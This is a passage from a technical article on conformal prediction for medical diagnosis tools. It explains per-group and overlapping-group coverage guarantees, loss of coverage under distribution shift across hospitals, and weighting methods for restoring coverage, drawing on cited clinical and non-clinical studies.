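These totals assume that the hospital can recruit equal numbers for every category. If it samples patients at random, the rarest category determines the total. Suppose that 4% of patients have the darkest skin type, half of these are women, and a quarter of those women are in the oldest age band. This group makes up 0.5% of patients, so the hospital would need to label about 40,000 patients to find 200 from the group. If 1% of the group had melanoma, setting a threshold for that diagnosis in this group would require labeling about four million patients.

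Even 200 patients per category may be too few when there are many categories. If each of 48 thresholds has a 1.5% chance of giving coverage below 85%, the chance that at least one group falls below that level is about 50%. A developer who wants to be confident about all the groups must either collect data from more patients in each or accept longer sets.

In their work on fair conformal predictors, Lu and colleagues used 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. They set a separate threshold for each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which range from lightest to darkest, and another for photographs with no recorded type. With a 90% coverage target, separate thresholds reduced their measure of the differences in coverage between skin types only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024 with one nonconformity score and from 0.026 to 0.022 with another. The same measure applied to set size rose from 3.5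 to 9.7 with the first score and from 3.6 to 9.1 with the second. Patients with the lightest and darkest skin received the largest sets.

Coverage in this experiment was already fairly even, so separate thresholds had little to correct. The longer lists may reflect greater uncertainty. Lu and colleagues suggest that malignant lesions are more common among the lightest-skinned patients and that only about 4% of the photographs in the dataset show the darkest skin. Even so, equal coverage is an incomplete test of fairness, because a patient whose list contains many more conditions gets less help from the tool.

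Mehrtens and colleagues also object that if a hospital did manage to collect so many labelled cases of rare conditions, it might do better to use them to train a more accurate model. The extra training data could shorten the lists and improve the weakest predictions. However, without some calibration data for the group concerned, nobody would know whether its coverage had reached the target.

### Overlapping groups

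Patients belong to several groups at once, and a hospital may want guarantees for women, for older patients and for people with dark skin without forming every combination. It can compute a threshold for each group and give each patient the most lenient one that applies. This preserves the guarantee for every group, but it can make the prediction sets much larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a more precise method.

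They start from a mathematical equivalence. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every individual if and only if

E[*f*(*X*) · (**1**{the set contains *Y*} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function *f* of the patient's features *X*, where *Y* is the true diagnosis and **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Satisfying this for all functions is impossible, but a developer can choose a smaller family. If *f* is always 1, the equation expresses ordinary marginal coverage. If *f* is 1 for women and 0 for men, it expresses coverage among women. A family with one such function for each group gives coverage in all of them, even if they overlap.

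The method replaces the single threshold with a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. An older woman with dark skin gets the adjustments for women, older patients and patients with dark skin. The method chooses the adjustments that minimise a penalty on the calibration scores. With a 90% target, a score above its threshold is penalised nine times as heavily as a score the same distance below. At the minimum, changing the adjustment for women cannot reduce the penalty, so about 90% of the women's scores must be at or below their thresholds. The same is true of every other group.

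The calculation also includes the new patient, with a trial value for the unknown score, just as the standard recipe uses *n* + 1. In simulations with only 10 to 20 calibration cases per adjustment, an earlier method that left out the new patient fell noticeably short of its target, while the new method stayed close to it.

For each group *G* in a collection of |𝒢| groups, Gibbs and colleagues prove that

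1 − α ≤ coverage in *G* ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢| / [(*n* + 1) · P(*G*)],

where P(*G*) is the group's share of patients. The upper limit requires scores without ties. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 12 overlapping groups. If the smallest contains 4% of patients, about 6,000 calibration patients are enough to keep its excess coverage within five percentage points. With fewer, the lower limit still holds, but the sets may be longer than they need to be. The saving compared with 48 separate thresholds comes from giving up the guarantee for combinations. Adding older women with the darkest skin as a thirteenth group, at 0.5% of patients, would raise the requirement to about 52,000.

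Like the standard guarantee, this one holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The method also takes more computation for each new patient. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a rival approach, reports that this method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in practice, partly because the method's guarantee is stronger.

The functions in the family can also describe changes in the mix of patients, such as a larger share of older people. Coverage then holds for every change in the chosen family, but only if patients with given features are as likely to have each disease as before. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends Mondrian calibration to overlapping groups that depend partly on the diagnosis, such as women with melanoma.

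### Separate thresholds across 82 hospitals

The most detailed clinical test of these repairs is by You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. They used data from the first day of treatment to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The eICU dataset provided 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, and MIMIC-IV provided 58,879 patients from six care units in a single hospital. Their three models were logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a small neural network.

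You and colleagues grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement. Whether a measurement is missing can depend on the patient's condition as well as the hospital's habits, and a model may be less reliable without it. The researchers chose the measurement whose availability varied most between sites, based on sites they kept out of training, calibration and testing. In eICU, this was urine output in five of ten divisions of the hospitals and the highest bicarbonate level in the other five. They then compared one threshold for all patients with a separate threshold for each group.

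Their main measure, the gap, is the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage. The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Common threshold | Separate thresholds | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| eICU, decision trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
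| MIMIC-IV, decision trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Separate thresholds reduced the gap in all six cases, by a median of 1.9 points. Five of the reductions were statistically distinguishable from zero. The sixth, for the decision trees in eICU, was not, and only about 1% of patients there received a different set. The gap counts excess coverage as well as shortfalls, so a smaller gap does not always mean fewer misses in the worse-off group. For those trees, the average shortfall was 1.7 points with either method, and only the excess coverage fell.

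These figures combine patients from all the test hospitals. When You et al. calculated the gap within each eICU hospital and averaged the results, most of the benefit disappeared. The gap fell by 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network. It grew by 0.23 points for the decision trees, though this increase was too small to be statistically reliable. On average, hospitals would have seen less improvement than the pooled figures show with any of the three models.

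For logistic regression and the neural network, the main cause was cancellation. In an invented example from You and colleagues, two hospitals are equally large. At the first, coverage is 80% for patients with the measurement and 100% for those without it. At the second, the figures are reversed. Both groups have exactly 90% coverage when the hospitals are combined, but at each hospital one group's coverage is ten percentage points too low and the other's is ten points too high. Separate thresholds can correct a group's average across hospitals without correcting its coverage at any one hospital.

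The reversal for the decision trees came from weighting. A hospital that seldom records urine output contributes many patients to the group without the measurement and few to the group with it, so each group's pooled coverage mostly reflects the hospitals where that group is common. Among hospitals with patients in both groups, the pooled result was a reduction of 0.52 points. It became an increase of 0.19 points when the researchers gave each hospital the same weight in both groups.

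Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without one measurement also did little for patients who lacked a different one. You and colleagues checked coverage for every eligible measurement, between 83 and 106 in each eICU division. For the decision trees, the worst coverage gap was 11.8 points with a common threshold and 11.6 with separate ones. Dividing patients into three groups by predicted risk reduced the gap to 2.0 points. But grouping by risk doesn't guarantee coverage for patients with missing measurements, and the groups change if the developer updates the model that defines them.

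They also tried the method of Gibbs and colleagues on samples of 2,000 test patients, using the decision trees and a family built from predicted risk and the total amount of missing data. In eICU, this method's worst gap across all measurements was 5.5 points, compared with 12.5 for separate thresholds on one measurement and 3.9 for the three risk groups. Its shortfall was the smallest, at 2.2 points compared with 3.2 for the risk groups, so more of its gap was excess coverage. Adding the selected measurement to the family reduced the gap for that measurement's two groups in eICU but slightly increased it in MIMIC-IV. A guarantee for chosen groups evidently does not ensure good results at new sites, where exchangeability may fail.

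The largest failure was among patients who died. Overall coverage in eICU was 89.5% with the decision trees and separate thresholds for the recorded and missing groups. Coverage was 97.0% for survivors but only 16.1% for patients who died, so the prediction sets for most patients who died did not include death. These misses had little effect on the overall figure because deaths made up only 8% to 11% of the test patients.

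Coverage of deaths depended heavily on the scale of the model's probabilities. In a test by You and colleagues, multiplying the predicted odds of death by four and recalibrating raised coverage of deaths to 59.3% without changing the ranking of patients by risk. Dividing the odds by four reduced it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%. Logistic regression, trained with extra weight on deaths, covered 88.5% of them. Two models can thus rank patients about equally well and have the same overall coverage, but differ greatly in how many deaths their prediction sets include.

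A separate threshold for each outcome raised the decision trees' coverage of deaths to 90.3%. But the prediction sets still missed every death among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk, where doctors would least expect deaths. Using six thresholds, one for each combination of risk group and outcome, raised coverage of deaths in the lowest-risk group to 91.6%. However, 63.7% of all patients then received a set containing both survival and death, compared with 24.6% when the thresholds depended on outcome alone. The threshold for low-risk deaths was based on only 18 to 35 calibration patients, although each calibration set contained more than 10,000.

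## What happens to coverage when patients differ from the calibration data

You and colleagues calibrated their thresholds at some hospitals and tested them at others, much as a hospital would use a tool it bought already calibrated. The coverage theorem offers no guarantee here, because the new patients may not be exchangeable with the calibration patients. Coverage may still be near its target or far below it.

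About 90% of the calibration patients' true diagnoses score at or below the fixed threshold *q̂*, which is 0.82 in the example of the breathless patient. At a new hospital, coverage is the share of patients whose true diagnoses score at or below that same number. Suppose the model tends to give true diagnoses lower probabilities there, so that only 75% of them score 0.82 or less. Coverage is then 75%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

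Coverage depends only on the share of scores on each side of the threshold. The second hospital's scores could look quite different from the first's, and coverage would still be 90% as long as 90% of them were 0.82 or less. Coverage can also rise if the new patients are easier to diagnose. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance which way coverage will move. It falls if outcomes become less predictable over time and rises if they become more predictable.

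### How two hospitals can differ

Several kinds of difference can move the scores, and some of them have names in statistics.

| What differs | Example | Why coverage may fall |
|---|---|---|
| The patients (covariate shift) | More patients are old and have several illnesses, but people with the same findings are as likely as before to have each disease | The model does worse on older patients |
| Disease frequency (label shift) | Pulmonary embolism causes 15% of cases instead of 5%, but looks the same as before | The model gives embolisms low probabilities |
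| Equipment or laboratory practice | The hospital uses another scanner, or stains its tissue slides differently | The model was not trained on such images |
| The link between findings and disease (concept shift) | A fever with a dry cough often meant COVID-19 in 2020, but never in 2018 | The model still gives high probabilities to the old explanations |
| Recorded measurements | The hospital rarely measures lactate, so software fills in a typical value | The model loses information about the patient |

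These differences often occur together. A specialist centre may have sicker patients, more disease and newer scanners than the hospital that supplied the calibration data. Missing measurements can cause trouble, as You and colleagues point out, because both the share of patients without a measurement and the model's errors among those patients can change. Patients who go untested because they look well will differ from those who go untested because their hospital cannot afford the test.

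The extreme case is a new disease that the model has no category for. No threshold can put it on the list, so coverage is zero for patients who have it.

### A change in disease frequency alone

A change in disease frequency is easy to overlook because it can lower a tool's coverage even if the tool works exactly as well as before on patients with the disease and on patients without it. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 60% of patients with a disease and 93.3% of patients without it. The table shows the resulting coverage for 1,000 patients at two hospitals.

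| | 10% have the disease | 40% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 400 |
| Misses among them | 40 | 160 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 600 |
| Misses among them | 60 | 40 |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 80% |

The tool meets a 90% target at the first hospital. At the second, total misses double and misses among sick patients quadruple. If π is the share of patients with the disease, overall coverage is 0.6π + 0.933(1 − π), so it falls by 3.3 percentage points for every ten-point rise in π. If a developer instead calibrates the tool in a specialist clinic and sells it to general practices, overall coverage may improve even though sick patients are no safer than before.

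The effect is larger when coverage differs more between diagnoses. In the intensive-care study by You and colleagues, the decision trees covered about 97% of survivors but only 16% of deaths. At those rates, overall coverage would be about 77% in a unit where a quarter of patients died instead of about a tenth.

Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis keeps coverage within each diagnosis at its target, even if the mix of diagnoses differs between the hospital that supplied the calibration data and the one using the tool. This works only if patients with the same diagnosis are similar at both hospitals. Patients at a referral centre may have more advanced disease, or may have been sent there because their cases puzzled other doctors.

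### A limit on the loss

When calibration patients come from one population and new patients from another, guaranteed coverage can fall by at most the distance between the two populations. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The limit holds because "the prediction set contains the true diagnosis" is one such event, so its probability cannot differ between the populations by more than this distance.

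Barber and colleagues prove a more general result, which allows every calibration patient to come from a different distribution and the patients to depend on one another. For the standard recipe it is

lost coverage ≤ [*d*(*R*(*Z*), *R*(*Z*¹)) + … + *d*(*R*(*Z*), *R*(*Z*ⁿ))] / (*n* + 1).

Here *Z* is the sequence of *n* calibration patients followed by the new patient, and *Z*ⁱ is that sequence with the new patient and the *i*-th calibration patient swapped. *R* maps a sequence of patients to their scores, and *d* is the total variation distance. When the patients are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

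Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration patients, and its laboratory replaced an analyser after the first 50. The other 949 are like the patients it now treats. Even if the first 50 are nothing like current patients, each adds at most 1 to the sum, and the others add nothing. The loss is therefore at most 50/1,000, so coverage is at least 85% against a target of 90%. This limit is cautious, because the worst case in this example is that all 50 old scores are very low. The threshold is then the 850th smallest of the 949 relevant scores, and coverage is 850/950, or 89.5%.

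The formula uses scores instead of full patient records, and Barber and colleagues stress how much this helps. Two hospitals' records may differ in hundreds of ways that do not affect the model's errors, and those differences do not count. A still narrower measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves that show the share of scores at or below each value. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that this distance is often much smaller than total variation, so limits based on it are generally tighter. You and colleagues use it in their own limit. If calibration patients are independent and scores have no ties, average coverage at the new site differs from its target by at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance plus 1/(*n* + 1).

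None of these limits helps a hospital that knows nothing about how its patients differ from the calibration patients. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* notes that estimating total variation distance is impractical without the probability densities of the two populations. Comparing scores is simpler, but the score of a true diagnosis is unknown until someone establishes the diagnosis. A hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses to estimate the distance could instead count how many its prediction sets missed.

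Barber and colleagues say that their limit is useful when a developer has some prior knowledge, for example that the patient population changes only gradually and that recent patients are the best guide. In that case, they propose giving recent patients more weight in calibration. They write that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if new patients are nothing like the old ones.

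The limits also add the distance between populations to the target error rate, so even a small distance can allow far more errors than an ambitious target does. Olsson and colleagues aimed for 99.9% coverage in detecting prostate cancer. A distance of 0.02 would allow misses to rise from 0.1% of patients to 2.1%, or 21 times as many.

### Tests on patients from other hospitals

Mehrtens and colleagues tested the effects of a change of hospital and a change in disease frequency separately. They used tissue slides from CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node samples from five Dutch medical centres. They trained and calibrated their networks on small image patches from three of the centres and also tested them on patches from the other two, where coverage fell short of its target. They then resampled patches from the original three centres to change the proportion with tumour, and coverage missed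 its target again, as in the two-hospital example above.

When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 patches from the new centres, coverage returned to its target, which supports the explanation that the old threshold caused the shortfall. But the new calibration patches came from the same collection as the test patches, so the two sets probably included patches from the same slides. A harder test would be to recalibrate on one group of patients and measure coverage on another. Mehrtens and colleagues present their results as curves and do not state the size of the shortfall.

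Coverage sometimes holds at new hospitals. The largest clinical test in which it held was by You and colleagues. With a common threshold, their three models averaged 89.5% to 89.8% coverage at eICU hospitals that had supplied no training or calibration data. Two features probably helped. Each calibration set contained more than 10,000 patients from several hospitals, so it included much of the variation between sites. Death rates were also similar, at 7% to 10% in the calibration sets and 8% to 11% in the test sets.

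In MIMIC-IV, calibrating on one care unit and testing on another in the same hospital gave coverage of 88.1% for logistic regression, 89.9% for the neural network and 90.4% for the decision trees. These averages are good, but they don't show the uneven coverage between hospitals or the missed deaths.

Whether coverage holds can depend on the model's inputs. In *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity in blood. They had four groups of patients from separate studies, 936 people in all, of whom 248 died. They trained and calibrated on three groups and tested on the fourth, using each group as the test once. One version of their logistic regression used the activity of 7,660 genes, and another used 50 summary scores, each describing a biological process such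 as inflammation. Against a target of 90%, average coverage was 56.4% with the genes and 91.0% with the summary scores.

Calibrating on patients from the test group brought coverage close to its target with both kinds of input. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the difference between groups caused the loss of coverage. They suggest that summarising thousands of genes removes much of the variation specific to one study.

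The success of the summaries is less impressive because that model barely distinguished patients who died from those who survived. Given one of each, it had a 56% chance of assigning the higher risk to the patient who died, compared with 50% for guessing. When there are only two possible outcomes, a weak model can maintain coverage by often including both in its prediction. The smallest group also had only 35 patients, nine of whom died.

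### The kidney-disease study

The largest clinical loss of coverage among these studies is in Eniolade (2026), *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Eniolade built five models to recognise chronic kidney disease from 400 records from a hospital in Vellore, India, using 279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. Eniolade then tested the models on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The target coverage was 90%.

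| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients given one answer | Boston patients given no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80% | 20% |
| Boosted trees | 96.7% | 22.7% | 47% | 53% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 94% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 99% | 1% |

Logistic regression's coverage was already below the target in Vellore. Eniolade attributes this to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the theorem holds however poor the probabilities are. Chance is a more likely explanation, because there were only 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients.

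In Boston, logistic regression gave every patient exactly one answer, and 23.7% of those answers were right. Of the 97 patients, 23 had kidney disease (also 23.7%), so a tool that told every patient they had the disease would have been right just as often.

The difference in disease frequency, 62.5% in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston, cannot explain the collapse in coverage. The random forest failed to cover two of the 61 Vellore test patients. Even if both were among the 23 without kidney disease, coverage would have been 91% for patients without the disease and 100% for those with it. At Boston's disease frequency, those rates would still give overall coverage of 93%. Nearly all of the loss must therefore come from worse performance within each class.

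The data provide a likely reason. Boston had no records of seven of the 24 inputs, among them appetite, swelling and several urine findings. Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore, where most patients had kidney disease. The disease was also defined differently in Boston, by a formula based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Because creatinine was also one of the models' inputs, they should have been able to rank the Boston patients reasonably well, but their rankings were close to chance. This suggests that transferring the data caused much of the failure.

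Eniolade describes the Boston test as a stress test and warns against treating it as an estimate of performance in a real clinic. The patients came from a small demonstration dataset released for software development and workshops. The study shows how completely a coverage figure can fail when a hospital's records do not match the inputs the model was built for, but it does not indicate how much coverage a typical hospital would lose.

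### One shift and eight different losses

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, shows how much the loss of coverage can vary when the same event disturbs several prediction tasks at once. The main data in what Lee calls a COVID-19 case study are a company's supply-chain records and include no patients, but the result is still useful for medicine. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020 and calibrated them on half of the records from February to July. The table compares coverage on the other half with coverage after July. The last column gives the loss of coverage in a similar test that used only records from 2018 and 2019.

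| What the model predicted | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Loss in the 2019 test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.0 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.6 |
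| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each figure for 2020 is an average over 50 training runs with different random seeds. The calibration sets held at least 35,000 records, so an unlucky calibration sample cannot explain the drops in coverage. In ordinary times, testing on records from a few months later lowered coverage by at most two points.

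The loss of coverage depended on both the model and the task. For shipping conditions, one kind of boosted trees lost 71.6 percentage points and another lost 1.1. For shipping points, the first lost 18.5 and the second lost 61.8. Coverage also varied with the random seed. Half of the runs for shipping points kept coverage of about 90% or more, but others fell low enough to bring the average down to 72.7%. Runs with above-average coverage before the change tended to do worse afterwards.

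Lee traces the worst failures to models that relied heavily on one input whose values changed. For shipping conditions and sales groups, that input was the sales document number, and only about 2% of these numbers appeared both before and after the change. A careful developer of a medical tool would leave out such an input, so losses of 70 points may be rarer in clinics. But medical models can have the same kind of flaw, for instance by relying on marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

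Lee proposes measuring how much of a model's total reliance falls on its most important input, as an early warning of coverage loss. Across 16 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage (1 would mean identical rankings). But the measure worked poorly for random forests and neural networks, and none of the 16 tasks was clinical.

Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which loosens the threshold after misses and tightens it after successes as the true answers arrive. It raised coverage by 47.5 to 71.8 points in the three worst tasks, but the sets became much longer. They contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers for sales groups and about 30% of the 45 options for shipping conditions. Lee considers only the shipping condition sets short enough to use. Retraining the model every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 points for shipping conditions and 15.5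 for payment terms in a single run, but barely helped for sales groups. The adaptive method met its coverage guarantee, but the guarantee was of little use once the model had lost most of its ability to tell the answers apart.

### Why nobody may notice

A doctor cannot tell from a prediction set whether coverage has fallen. The set's size depends on the threshold and the model's probabilities for that patient, neither of which is computed using the patient's true diagnosis. If another laboratory's results lead the model to give the breathless patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, the set shrinks to {pneumonia}, even if the patient has something else.

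Naive Bayes gave a single answer for 99% of the Boston kidney patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong, although doctors would normally take a single answer as a sign of confidence. The boosted trees returned an empty set for 53% of the Boston patients, compared with 3% in Vellore, because neither answer was probable enough to pass a threshold computed from very easy cases. A hospital that tracked empty sets would have noticed that something was wrong with the boosted trees, but would have seen nothing unusual with logistic regression.

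Greater uncertainty is also an unreliable warning. In Lee's three worst tasks the models became more confident after July 2020, while in most of the milder cases they became less so, so monitoring confidence alone would have flagged the wrong tasks. Other methods can give a better warning. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) tested several ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty, without conformal prediction, on images that they rotated, shifted or blurred. Coverage generally fell as the distortion increased. With one method, however, the prediction sets for handwritten digits grew steadily larger as the digits were shifted further, so their size did reveal the problem.

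Accuracy can be equally misleading. For shipping conditions, the accuracy of Lee's models rose by about 12 percentage points after July 2020, while coverage fell by 71.6 points. The adaptive score Lee used may partly explain why the two moved in opposite directions. It gives a top answer with a probability of 98% a score of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.95 excludes that answer from the set even when it is correct. Coverage may therefore have fallen partly because the models' probabilities for some correct answers rose above the threshold. Still, much of the models' confidence was misplaced, since the gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies also widened.

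Software that detects changes in the data does not solve the problem by itself. Lee applied three standard detectors, and all three signalled a change in all eight tasks, including the sales office task, where coverage fell by only 0.1 points. The strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the size of the coverage loss. Comparing the scores of the true answers before and after July was no better. In one run, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two sets of scores was 0.96 for shipping conditions and 0.99 for sales offices, even though hardly any of the sales office scores had crossed the threshold when nearly all of them moved.

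Detectors that compare only patients' symptoms and test results can also miss a loss of coverage. If the same findings begin to indicate a different disease, the incoming data may look exactly as they did before. The hospital will discover the loss only when it compares its prediction sets with confirmed diagnoses, which can take months to obtain for some diseases.

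## Methods for restoring coverage in a new population

A hospital whose patients differ from those used for calibration can sometimes restore coverage without retraining the model. The table lists the main corrections and what each one needs in place of the exchangeability assumption.

| Method | What the new hospital supplies | What has to be true | What the theorem then guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
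| Weighted conformal prediction | Patient records without diagnoses | Patients with the same findings are as likely as before to have each disease | Average coverage at the target, if the weights are exactly right |
| Label-shift weighting | The frequency of each disease | Each disease produces the same findings as before | Average coverage at the target, if the frequencies are exactly right |
| Local recalibration | Patients with confirmed diagnoses | Later patients resemble these local ones | The ordinary guarantee |
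| Adaptive conformal inference | Each patient's diagnosis, soon after the prediction | The diagnoses arrive and are correct | A long-run miss rate close to the target |

Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) argues that there is no "knowledge-free" way around a violated assumption. Even the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which Hullman thinks assumes the least, requires the developer to choose which kinds of change it should withstand. Hullman also warns against dismissing every conformal method because of the limits of the simplest one.

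### Weighting the calibration patients

Suppose that 20% of patients were over 75 at the hospital that supplied the calibration data, but 60% are over 75 at the hospital that bought the tool. Older patients are then underrepresented in the calibration set, and one remedy is to give each of them more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that this restores coverage. The weight *w*(*x*) of a patient with features *x* is how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they were at the old one. Here it is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for older patients and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for younger ones.

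In the standard recipe, each of the *n* calibration patients and the new patient has an equal share of 1/(*n* + 1). In the weighted version, the share of calibration patient *i* is

*pᵢ* = *w*(*Xᵢ*) / [*w*(*X*₁) + … + *w*(*Xₙ*) + *w*(*x*)],

where *x* now stands for the new patient's features. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all calibration patients with that score or less add up to at least 1 − α. The new patient's own share never counts towards this total, because nobody knows that patient's true score.

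If 20 of the 99 calibration patients in the earlier example are over 75, as the breathless patient is, the weights add up to 20 × 3 + 79 × 0.5 + 3 = 102.5. Nine calibration patients scored above the old threshold of 0.82. If five of them are over 75, the calculation might go as follows.

| Threshold | Older patients above it | Younger patients above it | Weight above it, with the new patient | Share of total weight |
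|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 5 | 4 | 20.0 | 19.5% |
| 0.86 | 3 | 4 | 14.0 | 13.7% |
| 0.89 | 2 | 3 | 10.5 | 10.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 10.0 | 9.8% |

The share must be 10% or less, so the threshold rises to 0.90. The breathless patient's set now includes pulmonary embolism, which scores 0.85.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because the threshold depends mostly on the few patients with large weights. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is (*w*₁ + … + *wₙ*)² / (*w*₁² + … + *wₙ*²). This is about 50 for the 99 patients, so coverage would vary between calibration sets about as much as it does with 50 unweighted patients. The weighted guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that developers can get a guarantee for their own calibration set by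 aiming for a higher coverage level, which again makes the prediction sets longer.

The method fails when the two populations barely overlap. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), the threshold becomes infinite exactly when the calibration patients' shares add up to less than 1 − α. In the example, this happens for any patient whose weight is above about 11, meaning that such patients are more than 11 times as common at the new hospital as at the old one. These patients would receive a list of every diagnosis. If the old hospital never treated children, the ratio for a child is infinite and the theorem does not apply. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists among the usual assumptions that every kind of new patient must also occur in the calibration population.

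Weighting cannot correct a change in what the findings mean. If a fever with a dry cough now indicates a new disease, giving more weight to earlier patients with those symptoms only reproduces the old diagnoses.

### Estimating the weights

In practice, nobody knows the exact ratio, so it is usually estimated by training a second model to tell the new hospital's records from the old one's. If that model gives a record a probability *p* of coming from the new hospital, the weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), up to a constant that cancels out. Estimating the weights this way requires no diagnoses from the new hospital.

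Tibshirani and colleagues tested the approach on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five inputs. They resampled the test data to create a shift and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, compared with 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This was an easy test for logistic regression, one of their two estimation methods, because they created the shift in exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The other method, random forests, sometimes estimated the probability as exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so they limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

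Even with that restriction, a weight can be as high as 99, and one wrong weight of that size can change coverage substantially. Suppose the two hospitals' patients are alike and every weight should be 1, but the second model gives one of the 99 calibration patients a weight of 99, perhaps because of an odd laboratory code. That patient then has half the total weight. If the patient's score is the lowest, the threshold drops from the 90th smallest score to the 81st, and expected coverage falls to 81%. If the score is the highest, it becomes the threshold, expected coverage rises to 99%, and the sets become much longer.

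The weights are much easier to estimate when we know what changed between the two populations. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that keeps its patients' sex private but reveals what share of them are women. If the men at the two hospitals are alike, and so are the women, the weights depend only on that share, so nobody has to compare hundreds of measurements.

### A test on pairs of hospitals

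Tuwani and Beam (2023) ran the most informative clinical test of weighting, reported in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*. They used intensive-care records from eICU, as You and colleagues did. For each pair of hospitals, they trained and calibrated a model at the first and tested it at the second, aiming for 90% coverage and repeating the process over 100 random splits of the first hospital's data. They estimated the weights from 306 features per patient, without using any diagnoses or outcomes from the second hospital.

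| Prediction | Tests below 90% coverage, unweighted | Tests below 90% coverage, weighted | Average set size, unweighted | Average set size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or survival | 63% | 5% | 1.31 of 2 | 1.64 of 2 |
| Eight medical conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 of 8 | 6.81 of 8 |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

Without weighting, coverage of deaths and lengths of stay fell short by as much as 30 percentage points. Weighting greatly improved coverage, but it produced large prediction sets and wide ranges. An average set size of 1.64 means that at least 64% of patients received a set containing both death and survival. A range of 34 days is of little use for planning when three-quarters of the intensive-care stays in the data lasted less than three days.

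Tuwani and Beam take the lower failure rate as support for their hypothesis that differences in patients' features were the main reason coverage had fallen. The longer sets weaken that inference, since a long enough set will contain the right answer whatever caused coverage to fall. Their second model also told the hospitals apart very well. Given one patient from each of two hospitals, it gave the higher probability to the right one 94% of the time on average. With so little overlap between hospitals, a few calibration patients receive most of the weight and thresholds tend to be high.

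You et al. kept average coverage close to 90% in eICU without weighting, but they calibrated on several hospitals together and averaged coverage over the test hospitals. Tuwani and Beam calibrated at one hospital at a time and counted every pair of hospitals for which coverage fell short. A developer who can pool calibration data from many hospitals may therefore need weighting less.

Weighting is harder to evaluate for predictions of survival time. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 93.3% coverage on a breast cancer dataset, but this counts only patients whose event occurred during follow-up. Those patients tend to have earlier events than the rest, so the figure may not apply to patients who were still well when follow-up ended.

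### When only disease frequencies change

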